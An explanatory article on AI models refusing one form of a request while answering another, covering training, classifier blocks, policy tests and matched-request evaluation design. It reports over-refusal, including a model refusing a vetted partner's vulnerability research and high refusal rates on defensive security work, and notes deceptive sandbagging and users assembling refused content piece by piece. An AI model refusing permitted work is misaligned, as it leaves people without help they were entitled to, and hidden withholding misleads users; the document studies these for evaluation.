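# Inconsistent refusals of the same request in different forms

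## What the inconsistency looks like

Companies train AI language models to decline some requests. A model refuses inconsistently when it declines a request in one form but answers it, wholly or in large part, in another. For example, it may refuse to write a program but explain how such a program works, or refuse to write an essay but supply the outline. Sometimes the difference is sensible, but in other cases either the refusal or the answer is a mistake.

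*Project Glasswing* (2026), a post published on 18 May by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes two such cases. Cloudflare had run Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners for defensive security work, on more than fifty of its own code repositories. In one case, the model found and confirmed several serious bugs in how the code handled memory, then refused to write a demonstration exploit, which is code that proves an attacker could use a bug. It answered differently when the same request was framed differently. In the other case, the model first refused to do any vulnerability research on a project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

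The model was probably able to do the work it refused. Elsewhere in the same testing, Cloudflare watched it write code to trigger a suspected bug, compile and run the code, and revise its guess when the run failed.

Still, this is one company's report, and it gives no rates. Cloudflare also says that the same request could get different results from one run to the next. A model that refuses a request in half of all runs will refuse and then agree in a quarter of pairs of runs, even if nothing changes in between, so two tries aren't enough to show whether changing the environment had an effect. Mythos Preview was also a preview model without the additional safeguards of generally available models, so ordinary users may see different behavior.

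### What counts as a refusal

A student makes a harmless request, asking a model for a finished essay on the causes of the First World War. The model says it won't write the essay, but gives an outline with a thesis, five headings and a line of evidence under each. The essay is the *deliverable*, meaning what a fully cooperative answer would provide. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines to provide what the user asked for. This reply would have been a plain refusal if the model had only said it wouldn't write the essay. Because the model also gave an outline, the reply is *partial compliance*, which means it supplies some of the requested content and withholds the rest.

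Now the student opens a new conversation, asks only for an outline, and gets it. Her aim is the same as before, but she has changed the *form* of the request. Form covers everything that can vary while the aim stays the same: the deliverable, its completeness, the grammar (a question or a command), the type of task (writing, translating, summarising) and the request's place in the conversation.

An *over-refusal* is a refusal of a request that the applicable policy permits. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts any refusal of a benign task, such as translation or rephrasing, however sensitive the text. Refusing to translate a weapons manual is therefore an over-refusal under the second definition, but it may not be under the first, because a policy might well forbid the translation.

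Partial compliance is harder to define. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies by what they provide, whatever they announce, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then carry out the task, or the reverse. A reply that contains a recognisable part of the requested output is partial compliance. A reply that contains something useful but different is non-compliance with an "executed alternative". Three finished paragraphs of the student's essay would clearly be partial compliance, but her outline could fit either category. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses "partial compliance" for replies that give general, non-actionable information with no sign of refusing, and counts them as a kind of refusal. Anyone comparing rates across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

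The choice moves the numbers a lot. Li and colleagues put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found full compliance in 17% of replies, partial compliance in 4% and non-compliance in 77%. In most of the remainder a safety filter had blocked the request. On those figures partial compliance looks rare. But about 39% of the non-compliant replies went on to supply some substantive alternative, so a looser definition would have found much more of it. (The judge model, a language model that labelled the replies, agreed with human labels on 95% of the basic compliance decisions and only 83% of the executed alternatives, so the 39% is the softer figure.)

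### How a model learns to refuse

After only its initial training, a model predicts text and has at best a weak tendency to refuse requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, at each training stage its developers released. With only initial training, the model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

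Models learn to refuse during *post-training*, the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. Developers usually start by collecting requests paired with good replies, then adjust the model so that each successive word of the good reply becomes more probable, given the request and the words before it. Most pairs show ordinary help, and a few show a refusal of a harmful request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that it is often enough for refusals to make up about 5% of the examples to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's published recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for this stage. CoCoNot, one of the safety collections among them, supplies 10,957, or about half a per cent.

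A pair of this kind contains a request and a refusal, but not the rule behind the refusal. The model learns whatever best separates the refused requests from the rest in that data. If the refused examples mostly ask for complete, ready-to-use things while the answered ones mostly ask for explanations, a model could learn to refuse based on a request's form as well as its subject. It would then refuse a request in one form and answer it in another. This is a hypothesis about the cause, and these training figures alone don't establish it.

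OpenAI has tried to teach models the rule more directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the method used for the company's o1 and o3 models. A model first answers each request with the relevant policy text included and an instruction to consult it. A second model removes the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall the policy unprompted.

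After training the model on examples, developers reward preferred replies. They may show the model a better and a worse reply to the same request and train it to prefer the better one, as Olmo 3's developers did with about 150,000 pairs. Or they may have the model write its own replies, grade them with a scoring system, and make the high-scoring replies more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training on examples, then pairs, then scored replies, though the last stage rewards answers that a program can verify.

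During training, o3's reward depended on whether it had correctly refused. This kind of training treats refusal as a yes-or-no choice, so a small change in wording can determine whether the model answers a borderline request. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a fireworks compound, one worded a little more suspiciously. o3 answered the neutral request in full and refused the other in a single sentence. OpenAI has since moved to *safe-completion*, its term for an answer that gives as much help as policy allows and leaves out the restricted detail.

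Olmo 3 provides the best evidence of how much each stage contributes, because outsiders can test its intermediate versions. Latif and colleagues found that its unsafe-answer rate fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after training on the examples alone, rose during training on preference pairs, and was 3.9% in the final Instruct version. On a different benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8%. So in this model, the examples produced nearly all of the reduction, and later training reversed some of it. These results come from one small model, with one reply sampled per prompt, and they don't measure how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

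The post-training method matters as well as the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three post-training methods on three open models and found that the method changes how a model computes a refusal. Two models that learned from the same examples may therefore be inconsistent in different places.

The refusals Cloudflare met most likely come from Mythos Preview's training. Anthropic's system card for the model reports substantial post-training towards the values in the company's constitution for Claude. Cloudflare calls the refusals "organic" and the model's guardrails "emergent", which could suggest that nobody put them there, but the refusals are organic only in the sense that the model produced them rather than a filter.

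### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Many services put a classifier around the model, a separate filter that checks the exchange and can stop it. Such a stop, called a *classifier block*, can look much like a refusal to the user, but developers can tell the two apart, at least on Anthropic's service. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block arrives with an explicit stop code and a category such as "cyber", while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Software that checks only for errors will miss the block, because the response counts as successful. The blocks also continue until the developer removes or rephrases the blocked turn, so a test that runs several requests in one conversation could record repeated blocks as refusals by the model.

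*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened 7,664 prompts on several models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and an input classifier blocked another 794 prompts before the model could answer. Outside labellers had marked 517 of those blocked prompts benign. Half of the refusals a benchmark would report for Opus 5 came from this classifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks and 1,029 written refusals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks. Comparing refusal rates between these models would therefore mix written refusals and classifier blocks in different proportions.

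Filters alone can also treat the same content differently depending on its form. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 with the same forty digits in two layouts. No requests were blocked when the digits were written compactly, but 44% were blocked under the cyber category when the digits had spaces between them. The digits were harmless and later re-checks drew no blocks, so this was probably a false alarm. Anthropic expects the classifiers on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses in exchange for a wider safety margin.

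A filter may also pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. When the cyber classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 detect a cyber request, Anthropic has the older Opus 4.8 take over. An evaluator who sees a thorough answer to one form and a weak answer to another may be comparing two models. Responses also depend on the account. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page for the partner programme through which Cloudflare got access, announced three access tiers in October 2026, with reduced blocking for security professionals who qualify.

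In Cloudflare's two cases, the refusals came from the model itself rather than from a classifier. Anthropic used classifiers on Mythos Preview only to monitor exchanges, and chose not to block them so that trusted defenders could use the model.

### Which reply was the mistake

Even if the model refuses the full request and answers the smaller one with no filter involved, that pattern doesn't show which reply was wrong, or whether either was.

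The same replies to the student's same requests can be right or wrong, depending on the platform's policy. If she is using a general assistant whose policy doesn't forbid essays, the model should have written the essay. If she is sitting a take-home exam on a platform that forbids any help with the argument, the model was right to refuse the essay but wrong to provide the outline, because the examiner marks the argument. If she is using a tutoring site that allows help with planning but no finished homework, both replies were right.

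It matters to settle first which of the two answers is wrong, because the remedies are opposite. A developer who only wants the answers to match can do that by making the model refuse outlines too.

Models make both errors in practice. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models often wrongly refuse to help people defend computer systems. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. Even in a defensive context, they refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, and claiming to have authorisation made refusal more likely. The o3 pair shows the opposite error. OpenAI judged that the model should have withheld the detailed figures it gave in response to the neutrally worded request. GPT-5, with safe-completion training, withheld them and suggested safe alternatives.

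The case of Cloudflare's memory bugs is harder to judge. The model arguably should have written the exploit, since the code belonged to Cloudflare, Anthropic had vetted its partners and deliberately left blocking off, and a working demonstration separates a real bug from a false alarm. Finding the bugs but refusing to write the exploit looks much more defensible when the user is a stranger on a public model. Anthropic classes vulnerability detection as "dual use" and exploit development one step higher, as "high risk dual use", which it plans to block in many or most cases on general-release models with strong cyber skills. The two tasks also differ in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 found bugs in the Firefox browser but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, so at least for a user relying on that model, a confirmed bug was still far from an attack.

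The partner's whole purpose was to find bugs in its own code, so the model would have defeated the exercise by withholding them, even though one could argue for withholding them because a confirmed bug is most of what a skilled attacker needs.

When the environment changed, the task and the code stayed the same. If the change was as irrelevant as Cloudflare says, no policy could justify both replies. The refusal was almost certainly the wrong one, because a vetted company was asking for research on its own software.

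## Deciding whether the two answers ought to differ

To decide whether a model is at fault for refusing one form of a request and answering another, it is usually enough to check whether the applicable policy permits the full deliverable and, if it doesn't, whether the partial answer contains the substance the policy restricts.

If the policy permits the full deliverable, the refusal was an over-refusal, and the outline or explanation the model gave instead was harmless but too little. If the policy forbids the full deliverable, the refusal was right, but the partial answer was a leak if it contained the restricted content. If the partial answer left that content out, the difference between the two answers is justified.

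The same rule can lead to a justified difference, a leak or an over-refusal. The policy that Yuan and colleagues describe lets OpenAI's models give only a broad overview of commonly known car theft methods. If a user asks for a step-by-step guide to stealing a particular car, the model is justified in refusing the guide but giving the overview. If the "overview" lists the tools and the order of steps for that car, the model has leaked what it refused to provide. If a neighbourhood group asks for a finished leaflet warning owners about common methods, and the model lists the methods but won't write the leaflet, that is an over-refusal, because the leaflet would contain nothing that the list doesn't.

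The test also applies when the model answers the larger request and refuses the smaller one. If the policy permits answering the larger request, the refusal was the mistake. Otherwise the answer was a mistake, and the evaluator still has to check whether the smaller request asked for anything restricted.

The evaluator has to ask both questions about the request as the user made it, on the platform where they made it. What the user says about their purpose can matter as much as the content. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should politely refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general and the model could give it to someone else. So two requests for identical content can deserve different answers if one includes a threat, and an evaluator who looks only at the content would count a correct refusal as an over-refusal.

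When the policy is vague or doesn't cover a case, it's better to record the case as undecided than to force a verdict. A forced verdict would count disagreement with the evaluator's own opinion as the model's error.

### What counts as restricted substance

The second question is usually harder, because few policies list the exact facts that a model must withhold. OpenAI uses a threshold it calls "meaningful facilitation", which a reply crosses if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. According to Yuan and colleagues, a reply can do this by giving a procedure, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data or supplying ideas. Highly actionable or targeted support crosses the threshold, while general information does not.

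"Materially lower" implies a comparison with what the person could have done without the reply. An overview of well-known car theft methods adds very little to what a thief could already do, so the model can give it.

OpenAI's earlier policy based refusals on the request rather than the reply. The model was supposed to refuse outright if a prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. That standard makes inconsistency between forms more likely, because a request for a guide resembles a request for instructions far more than a request for an explanation does, even when both replies would contain the same facts. Under the newer threshold, both requests should get the same verdict if the replies would help a wrongdoer equally (leaving aside the exception for users who announce harmful intent).

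### How OpenAI trains models to give partial answers

Partial answers from OpenAI's newer models are often a trained result. Safe-completion training, which the company introduced with GPT-5, keeps the first step of its older method, in which a model writes example answers with the policy text in front of it. The older instruction told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. The new one offers three response modes:

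- **Direct answer**, for a harmless request, which the model answers in full.
- **Safe-completion**, for content that the policy restricts but doesn't forbid outright. The model gives high-level guidance that nobody could act on directly.
- **Refusal with redirection**, for a request that the model can't safely meet even in part. It declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

The bigger change comes in the next stage, where training rewards the model's own replies. One scoring model rates how helpful a reply is (h) and another rates how safe it is (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

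r = h × s

A reply can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Its s is 1 if it fully complies with the policy, 0 if the violation is severe or definite, and between 0 and 1 if the violation is borderline or minor.

Suppose a user asks for something that the policy forbids in full but allows in outline. With invented scores, three possible replies might compare like this:

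| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General outline | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The outline wins, so over many rounds of training the model becomes more likely to write outlines in such cases. An evaluator who treats every partial answer as an inconsistency would therefore penalize this model for doing what OpenAI trained it to do.

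If the policy permitted the full answer, its safety score would be 1 and its reward would be 0.95, higher than the outline's reward. The reward should therefore discourage over-refusal too, but only if the safety scorer applies the policy correctly. If the scorer wrongly gave this answer a safety score of 0.5, its reward would fall to 0.475, and the model would learn to give an outline when it should have completed the whole task.

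The same formula can favor an outline that leaks some restricted detail. On these figures, an outline with a safety score of only 0.2 would earn 0.12, slightly more than the bare refusal. But if a refusal offered good alternatives and scored 0.5 for helpfulness, the outline would need a safety score above 0.83 to beat it. So the amount of restricted detail in partial answers depends partly on how high a helpfulness score a good refusal gets.

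OpenAI's fireworks example shows the inconsistency the company wanted to fix. o3 answered the neutral wording, which its reasoning treated as a technical calculation, but refused the more suspicious wording, which it treated as a request for weapons instructions. GPT-5's reply to the neutral wording included a template for the calculation with no numbers in it. Under OpenAI's reading of its policy, that partial answer is justified because the numbers were the restricted information. However, Yuan and colleagues print only GPT-5's reply to the neutral wording, so the example doesn't establish that GPT-5 treats the two wordings alike.

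### How well the training worked

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model marked each reply safe or unsafe under the relevant policy, then rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1. It also sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", where the request looks legitimate but a detailed answer could serve a harmful purpose.

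The better-controlled comparison used two models built much like OpenAI's o4-mini and identical except for their safety training. The model with safe-completion training was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and over a point more helpful on malicious ones. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

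The other comparison was between two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to safe-completion training.

In both comparisons, the remaining unsafe replies tended to be less severe after safe-completion training. The difference was large on a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, which mixed requests where a detailed answer could be dangerous with harmless ones that looked similar. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on the biology prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

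OpenAI graded its own models against its own policies, using prompts that outsiders can't obtain. The best check on the results is a set of ratings from outside reviewers OpenAI recruited. They compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without being told which model wrote which reply or what the company's policy was. Three to five reviewers judged each pair.

| Human ratings | Replies rated safe | Rated the more helpful reply |
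|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when OpenAI asked them to weigh safety and helpfulness together, which suggests that people find the added advice and alternatives useful. The automatic helpfulness scale is weaker evidence of this because it favours the new method almost by design. It gives a refusal with safety advice a 2 and one with useful alternatives a 3, so a model that learns to add these will score higher whether or not anybody wants them.

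These scores don't measure consistency. They are averages over thousands of unrelated prompts, so a model could improve on all of them while still refusing to write an essay but supplying its outline, with no good reason for the difference. The results support the narrower claim that a model can give partial answers without becoming less safe overall.

Instead of giving part of the content, a model can explain its refusal and suggest something constructive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards doing this without changing which requests it refuses. A model trained with OpenAI's method might answer a restricted request with a general outline, while one steered with the *ALTSTEER* method should still decline and then suggest something else. Both replies might open with an apology and continue for several paragraphs, so an evaluator would need to compare what they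 contain.

### What the developers' own rules require

The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI help with both questions, though neither company gives a list that settles every case. The rules also bear on whether the model admits to holding something back, which neither question covers.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, says that if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic calls the alternative "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it's the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should make clear that it isn't helping. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* calls this a good rule for people as well.

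Under this rule a reply can withhold the right content and still be wrong. Suppose the student on the tutoring site asks for a finished essay, and the model gives her an outline as though she had asked for one. The site's policy justifies withholding the essay, but the model should have told her it was doing so. This is worth recording as a separate fault, because otherwise a developer might respond by letting the model write the essay, which would fix the wrong thing. Anthropic's rule doesn't require the model to explain why it is withholding something. OpenAI's training encourages explanations more, since its refusal mode includes a brief reason and its helpfulness score rewards refusals that give one.

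The constitution is less useful for deciding whether Claude should have produced a particular deliverable. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude's conduct harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic's more specific guidelines, on subjects such as cybersecurity, may settle some cases. The constitution rejects "refuse-if-in-doubt" helpfulness, so a vague worry isn't enough to justify a refusal. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

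OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the Spec's refusal style to safe completion in September 2025, expecting more helpful and transparent replies near safety boundaries. Under the 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), models should follow instructions except in categories that call for "refusal or safe completion". A model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the rest. This is close to a rule on partial help, but the surrounding passage is about instructions the model is unable to follow, so it's weaker evidence about content that a model withholds for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

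The current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI rebuilt it around five values, including minimising harm and being honest and transparent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know, which is slightly different from being open about what they are withholding. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the 2025 wording on refusals still applies.

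The change is probably smaller than the reorganisation suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. Even so, an evaluator should judge replies against the version in force on the day of the test and record that version's date.

Both companies warn that their models don't always follow these documents. A reader can therefore use a published rule to show that a reply was wrong, but not that the model was following the rule when it withheld something.

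### Whether a part is safer than the whole

Calling a difference justified assumes that someone with only an outline is still far from a finished product. That's often true, because the details are often the hard part. Many people could outline how to build an aeroplane, but very few could specify the dimensions, materials and tolerances it needs to fly. Yuan and colleagues make this assumption about biology when they link an answer's danger to how detailed and actionable it is. But they didn't test how far an outline would get someone, and their severity ratings are a language model's estimates of likely harm.

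One reply to this argument is that several answers can add up to restricted information, but this covers two different problems. In the first, a user opens with a respectable general discussion and then pushes the model towards quantities, tools or working code. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers doing this. The model's mistake is supplying the restricted detail later, not giving the early overview, and a check on each reply could in principle catch it.

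The second problem is harder to catch because no single reply breaks the policy. A user asks for ten pieces in ten separate conversations, gets each one because it is harmless alone, and then combines them. Safe-completion training doesn't obviously help, because its reward scores one reply to one prompt, with no penalty for what the user might collect elsewhere.

Users can get around a refusal by asking for the pieces separately only if they know which pieces to ask for and can join them without the skill they lacked in the first place. This is easy with an essay. If the tutoring site's model refuses to write a whole essay but will write any single paragraph, a student can get a five-paragraph essay in five requests. A complicated program is harder, because pieces written separately often don't fit together and making them fit can be most of the job. But that difficulty goes away if the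 model will also join the pieces.

The other reply is that the outline can be the hard part, as it was in the take-home exam. Someone attempting fraud may already write good letters and lack only an idea for a scheme that people would fall for. This is presumably why OpenAI counts ideas as a possible form of facilitation. A plan can therefore be over the threshold even if it has no operational detail.

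Language models have weakened the case for treating outlines of written work as safer than finished text. Turning a good outline into readable prose once took hours and some skill, but almost any model can now do it in seconds. If the essay adds only ordinary writing to the outline, providing the outline but refusing the essay does almost nothing to prevent harm.

Whether the two answers should differ depends on what the user still lacks after reading the partial answer. If they lack exact figures, working code or practical skill, and those are hard to get elsewhere, the difference is probably justified. If they would only have to write out the rest themselves, the two answers should have matched, and the policy determines which one was wrong. The model should have withheld the outline too if it would help someone do harm, and otherwise it should have written the essay.

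The answer can also change as tools improve. Anyone relying on Claude Opus 4.6 still had a great deal of work to do to turn a confirmed software bug into an exploit, but someone with access to a model like the one Cloudflare tested has less. An evaluator who judged a year ago that it was safe to reveal a bug but not the exploit would need to reconsider.

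## Writing requests that differ only in form

After deciding which answers should match, an evaluator can test whether they do with a *matched set*, a group of requests that have the same underlying aim but differ in one chosen aspect of form. If the requests differ in any other way, the model may be responding to that difference instead.

### Fixing the aim

The evaluator starts by describing in one sentence what the user would have, or could do, if the model cooperated fully. Every request in the set has to fit that description. "The user wants a methods section that hides the removal of 18 participants" is specific enough, but "The user wants help with a methods section" is not, because both honest and dishonest requests fit it.

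It is hard to find pairs in logs of real conversations instead of writing them. *RAW* (2026), which measures refusals by deployed models, illustrates the difficulty. One method matched refused requests with answered ones that had about the same risk score from a moderation tool, but the paired requests were for unrelated things. Requiring similar meaning as well left only 61 pairs from a pool of 2,207 risky requests to one model, and some of those came from a single template with different words filled in.

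User complaints are a better source of aims to test. In a small online survey reported in *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026), one respondent complained that Gemini declined to complete a learner's assignment but offered to explain the task, improve the writing and suggest references. This complaint provides an aim and several forms of request to test, though one anecdote can't establish an inconsistency.

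The aim also has to be something the model sometimes refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same text with and without a blank image attached. On neutral requests, the image changed the refusal rates of three of four commercial models by 2 percentage points or less. On harmless requests that sounded risky, three of the four refused 23 to 51 points more often with the image. A test using only neutral requests would have missed nearly all of this effect.

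Zhang and colleagues also made a sampling mistake that is easy to repeat. Their first 100 risky-sounding prompts came from the top of a file sorted by category and covered only two of its ten topics, so they had to rerun the test with 30 prompts from each.

### The aspects of form

The student's requests vary in completeness, from the whole essay to one section, an outline, or a template with blanks. Every version has to include the restricted element. If a template leaves a blank where that element would go, the model can provide the template without providing anything restricted.

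A rewritten request can ask for code, a critique or an explanation instead of text. Changing the deliverable is the easiest way to change the aim by accident, because a different deliverable often lets the user do something different. For example, a request to explain how to open a particular lock has the same aim as a request to open it, but a request to explain how the lock works does not.

Changing the grammar of a request can change what the user is requesting, though grammar looks like the simplest aspect to vary. A user who writes "Write the section" wants the same thing as one who writes "Could you write the section?" But a user who writes "Is it acceptable to write the section this way?" wants a judgement, and an evaluator who treats this as only a change in grammar will measure the wrong thing.

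How often a model produces a harmful response depends a good deal on the type of task. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave nine models harmful text and asked them to translate, polish, summarise, extend or explain it, or turn it into a story. Translation had the highest rate of harmful responses, at 51% on average. But someone who asks for a translation already has the content, so the model adds less than it would by writing the text from scratch, and treating the two requests differently may be justified. To isolate the effect of the task, the evaluator should include the same source text in every version of the request, even the one that asks for new writing.

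Testing each task with each kind of text is even better, because it helps separate a model's reaction to the task from its reaction to the text. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* combines five language tasks, including sentiment classification, with harmless text, alarming but safe text, and harmful instructions. It doesn't always treat rephrasing as harmless, since rephrasing a harmful instruction can itself do harm.

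The remaining aspect is the request's place in the conversation. A *cold request* opens a new conversation. To test the effect of place, the evaluator keeps the final request identical and changes only the turns before it. Earlier turns also carry information about the user, so the set needs a version with unrelated earlier turns of about the same length.

### A worked example

Suppose a psychologist tested 120 people, removed 18 after seeing that their results spoiled the effect, and wants to publish as though only 102 had taken part. Removing participants can be legitimate if the paper reports it, so the misconduct is hiding the removal. Suppose also that the platform's policy forbids helping researchers mislead their readers.

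| Request | What a fully cooperative reply would contain | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | A finished methods section that never mentions the 18 people | Same |
| Outline | A heading and one-line summary for each part, with the removal left out | Same |
| Bullet points | Everything the section would say, as notes | Same |
| Critique of a draft, for concealment | Advice on where the draft still gives the removal away | Same |
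| Critique of a draft, for honesty | Advice on whether the draft describes the sample truthfully | Changed |
| Explanation of the practice | An account of how hidden exclusions distort published results | Changed |
| Question about acceptability | A judgement on whether hiding the removal is acceptable | Changed |

Under this policy, the model should refuse the outline and the bullet points as well as the full text, because someone who has either one needs to add only ordinary prose to get the full text. If the model refuses the full text but supplies the bullet points, it still reveals the content it meant to withhold.

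The outline request needs more careful wording than the bullet-point request, because outlines normally omit details. An outline that lists only "Participants" conceals nothing, so the request has to specify a line about the sample that leaves out the removal.

A critique can serve the original aim, by helping the psychologist find the sentence that would alert a reviewer, or work against it, by checking the draft for honesty. Both kinds of critique require a draft, which the other requests don't have, so the fairest comparison for a critique that helps with concealment is a request to rewrite the same draft for the same purpose.

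The requests marked "Same" are all *operational*, meaning that they ask for something the user can put to use. The explanation and the question about acceptability are *inert*, since they ask only for an explanation or a judgement. A model that refuses to write the misleading section but explains why such sections mislead is being perfectly consistent. (An explanation isn't always inert. If the psychologist asks the model to explain how to word the paragraph so that nobody notices, the aim is the original one again.)

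In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) had a model rewrite requests for misconduct one feature at a time and sent both versions to eight models. When an instruction became a question about whether the action was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. This 36-point rise shouldn't go into a comparison of forms, because most of it could come from models answering the question correctly. The judge models decided whether each reply refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct, so they would presumably have counted "no, you have to report the exclusions" as a refusal, even though it fully answers the question.

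### Keeping everything else the same

The other rewrites in that study show which details an evaluator needs to keep constant when changing a request's form. Explicitly stating the facts that the requested text would hide raised refusals from 49% to 65%. Stating the user's personal motive raised them from 55% to 63%. Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving the document made little difference, but only 13 rewrites tested this, and the result is compatible with a change in refusals between a 10-point fall and a 6-point rise.

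If the request for the full text mentions the 18 people and the request for the outline mentions only "the final sample", the model will probably refuse the outline less often for that reason alone. The simplest way to prevent this is to start every request with the same background, word for word, and vary only the one sentence that follows it.

Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) used a model to rewrite the requests in *SciIntBench*, a set of 270 research-misconduct scenarios. They gave it a good list of things to preserve: the actors and their relationships, the stage of the study, the evidence, the user's awareness and motive, and the number and type of actions requested. The model also had to keep the versions comparable in length, detail and amount of work requested, and it couldn't add urgency or emotional pressure that wasn't already in the scenario.

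### Controls

Even a well-matched set needs extra requests, most importantly paraphrases that keep the deliverable fixed, because wording alone can change the refusal rate a lot. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked for recommendations of local businesses and professionals in several wordings. The wording that asked for a list never drew a refusal, while wordings that asked for advice, or whom to trust, drew refusals 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. An evaluator who used only one wording per form could easily have mistaken a gap like that for an effect of the deliverable. Three paraphrases of each form is a sensible minimum. If refusal rates vary as much among paraphrases of the outline request as they do between outlines and full texts, there is no good evidence that completeness matters.

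Each request should also have a clearly harmless twin. For the psychologist, this is a request for the same section, outline or bullet points with the exclusions reported. If the model refuses the honest outline as well, it isn't reacting to the concealment. Meguimtsop and colleagues built such twins, including for a scenario in which a researcher's training run stops early. The dishonest versions are requests for help presenting results the run never produced. The harmless version is a request to report the completed part and explain why the run ended.

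The matched request should differ from the refused one as little as possible. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) has a model build controls by removing whatever triggers the refusal, but also by changing the request's target and meaning. An answer to such a control shows that the tested model will answer some requests, but not which change made the difference.

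A request that the model should always refuse is a useful control, because a model that answers everything will look perfectly consistent. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, found that one Mistral model without a safety prompt fully refused under 1% of safe requests but also only 23.5% of clearly unsafe ones. It is best to take the control from a published set of harmful requests and test it first, since models don't reliably refuse every request in these sets. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, current models' written refusal rates ranged from about 60% to 98% on the harmful sets.

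The requests should also be of similar length, although length may matter less than one would guess. Zhang and colleagues padded risky-sounding requests with neutral filler and sent them to a small open model. The model refused 54% of the requests without padding and between 47% and 54% with it, even when the filler ran to more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). This result comes from only one model, though, and keeping lengths similar takes almost no effort.

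The surrounding instructions matter more. In the same study, a standing instruction that only told Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to the text of the request raised refusals by 10 points, so tests should use identical instructions for all versions of a request.

### Checking that the requests are equivalent

The person who wrote the requests is a poor judge of whether they match. At least two other people should read each pair alongside the sentence that states the aim, without seeing any model's replies. They should judge whether full cooperation with each request would give the user what the sentence describes, and whether the requests differ in anything besides the chosen aspect of form.

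Meguimtsop and Acuna's codebook is a good checklist for the second question. It covers nine features, including whether the request states a motive, names a victim, states the hidden facts, claims that nobody is harmed or calls the practice common. A pair matches if both requests get the same codes on every feature except the one being tested.

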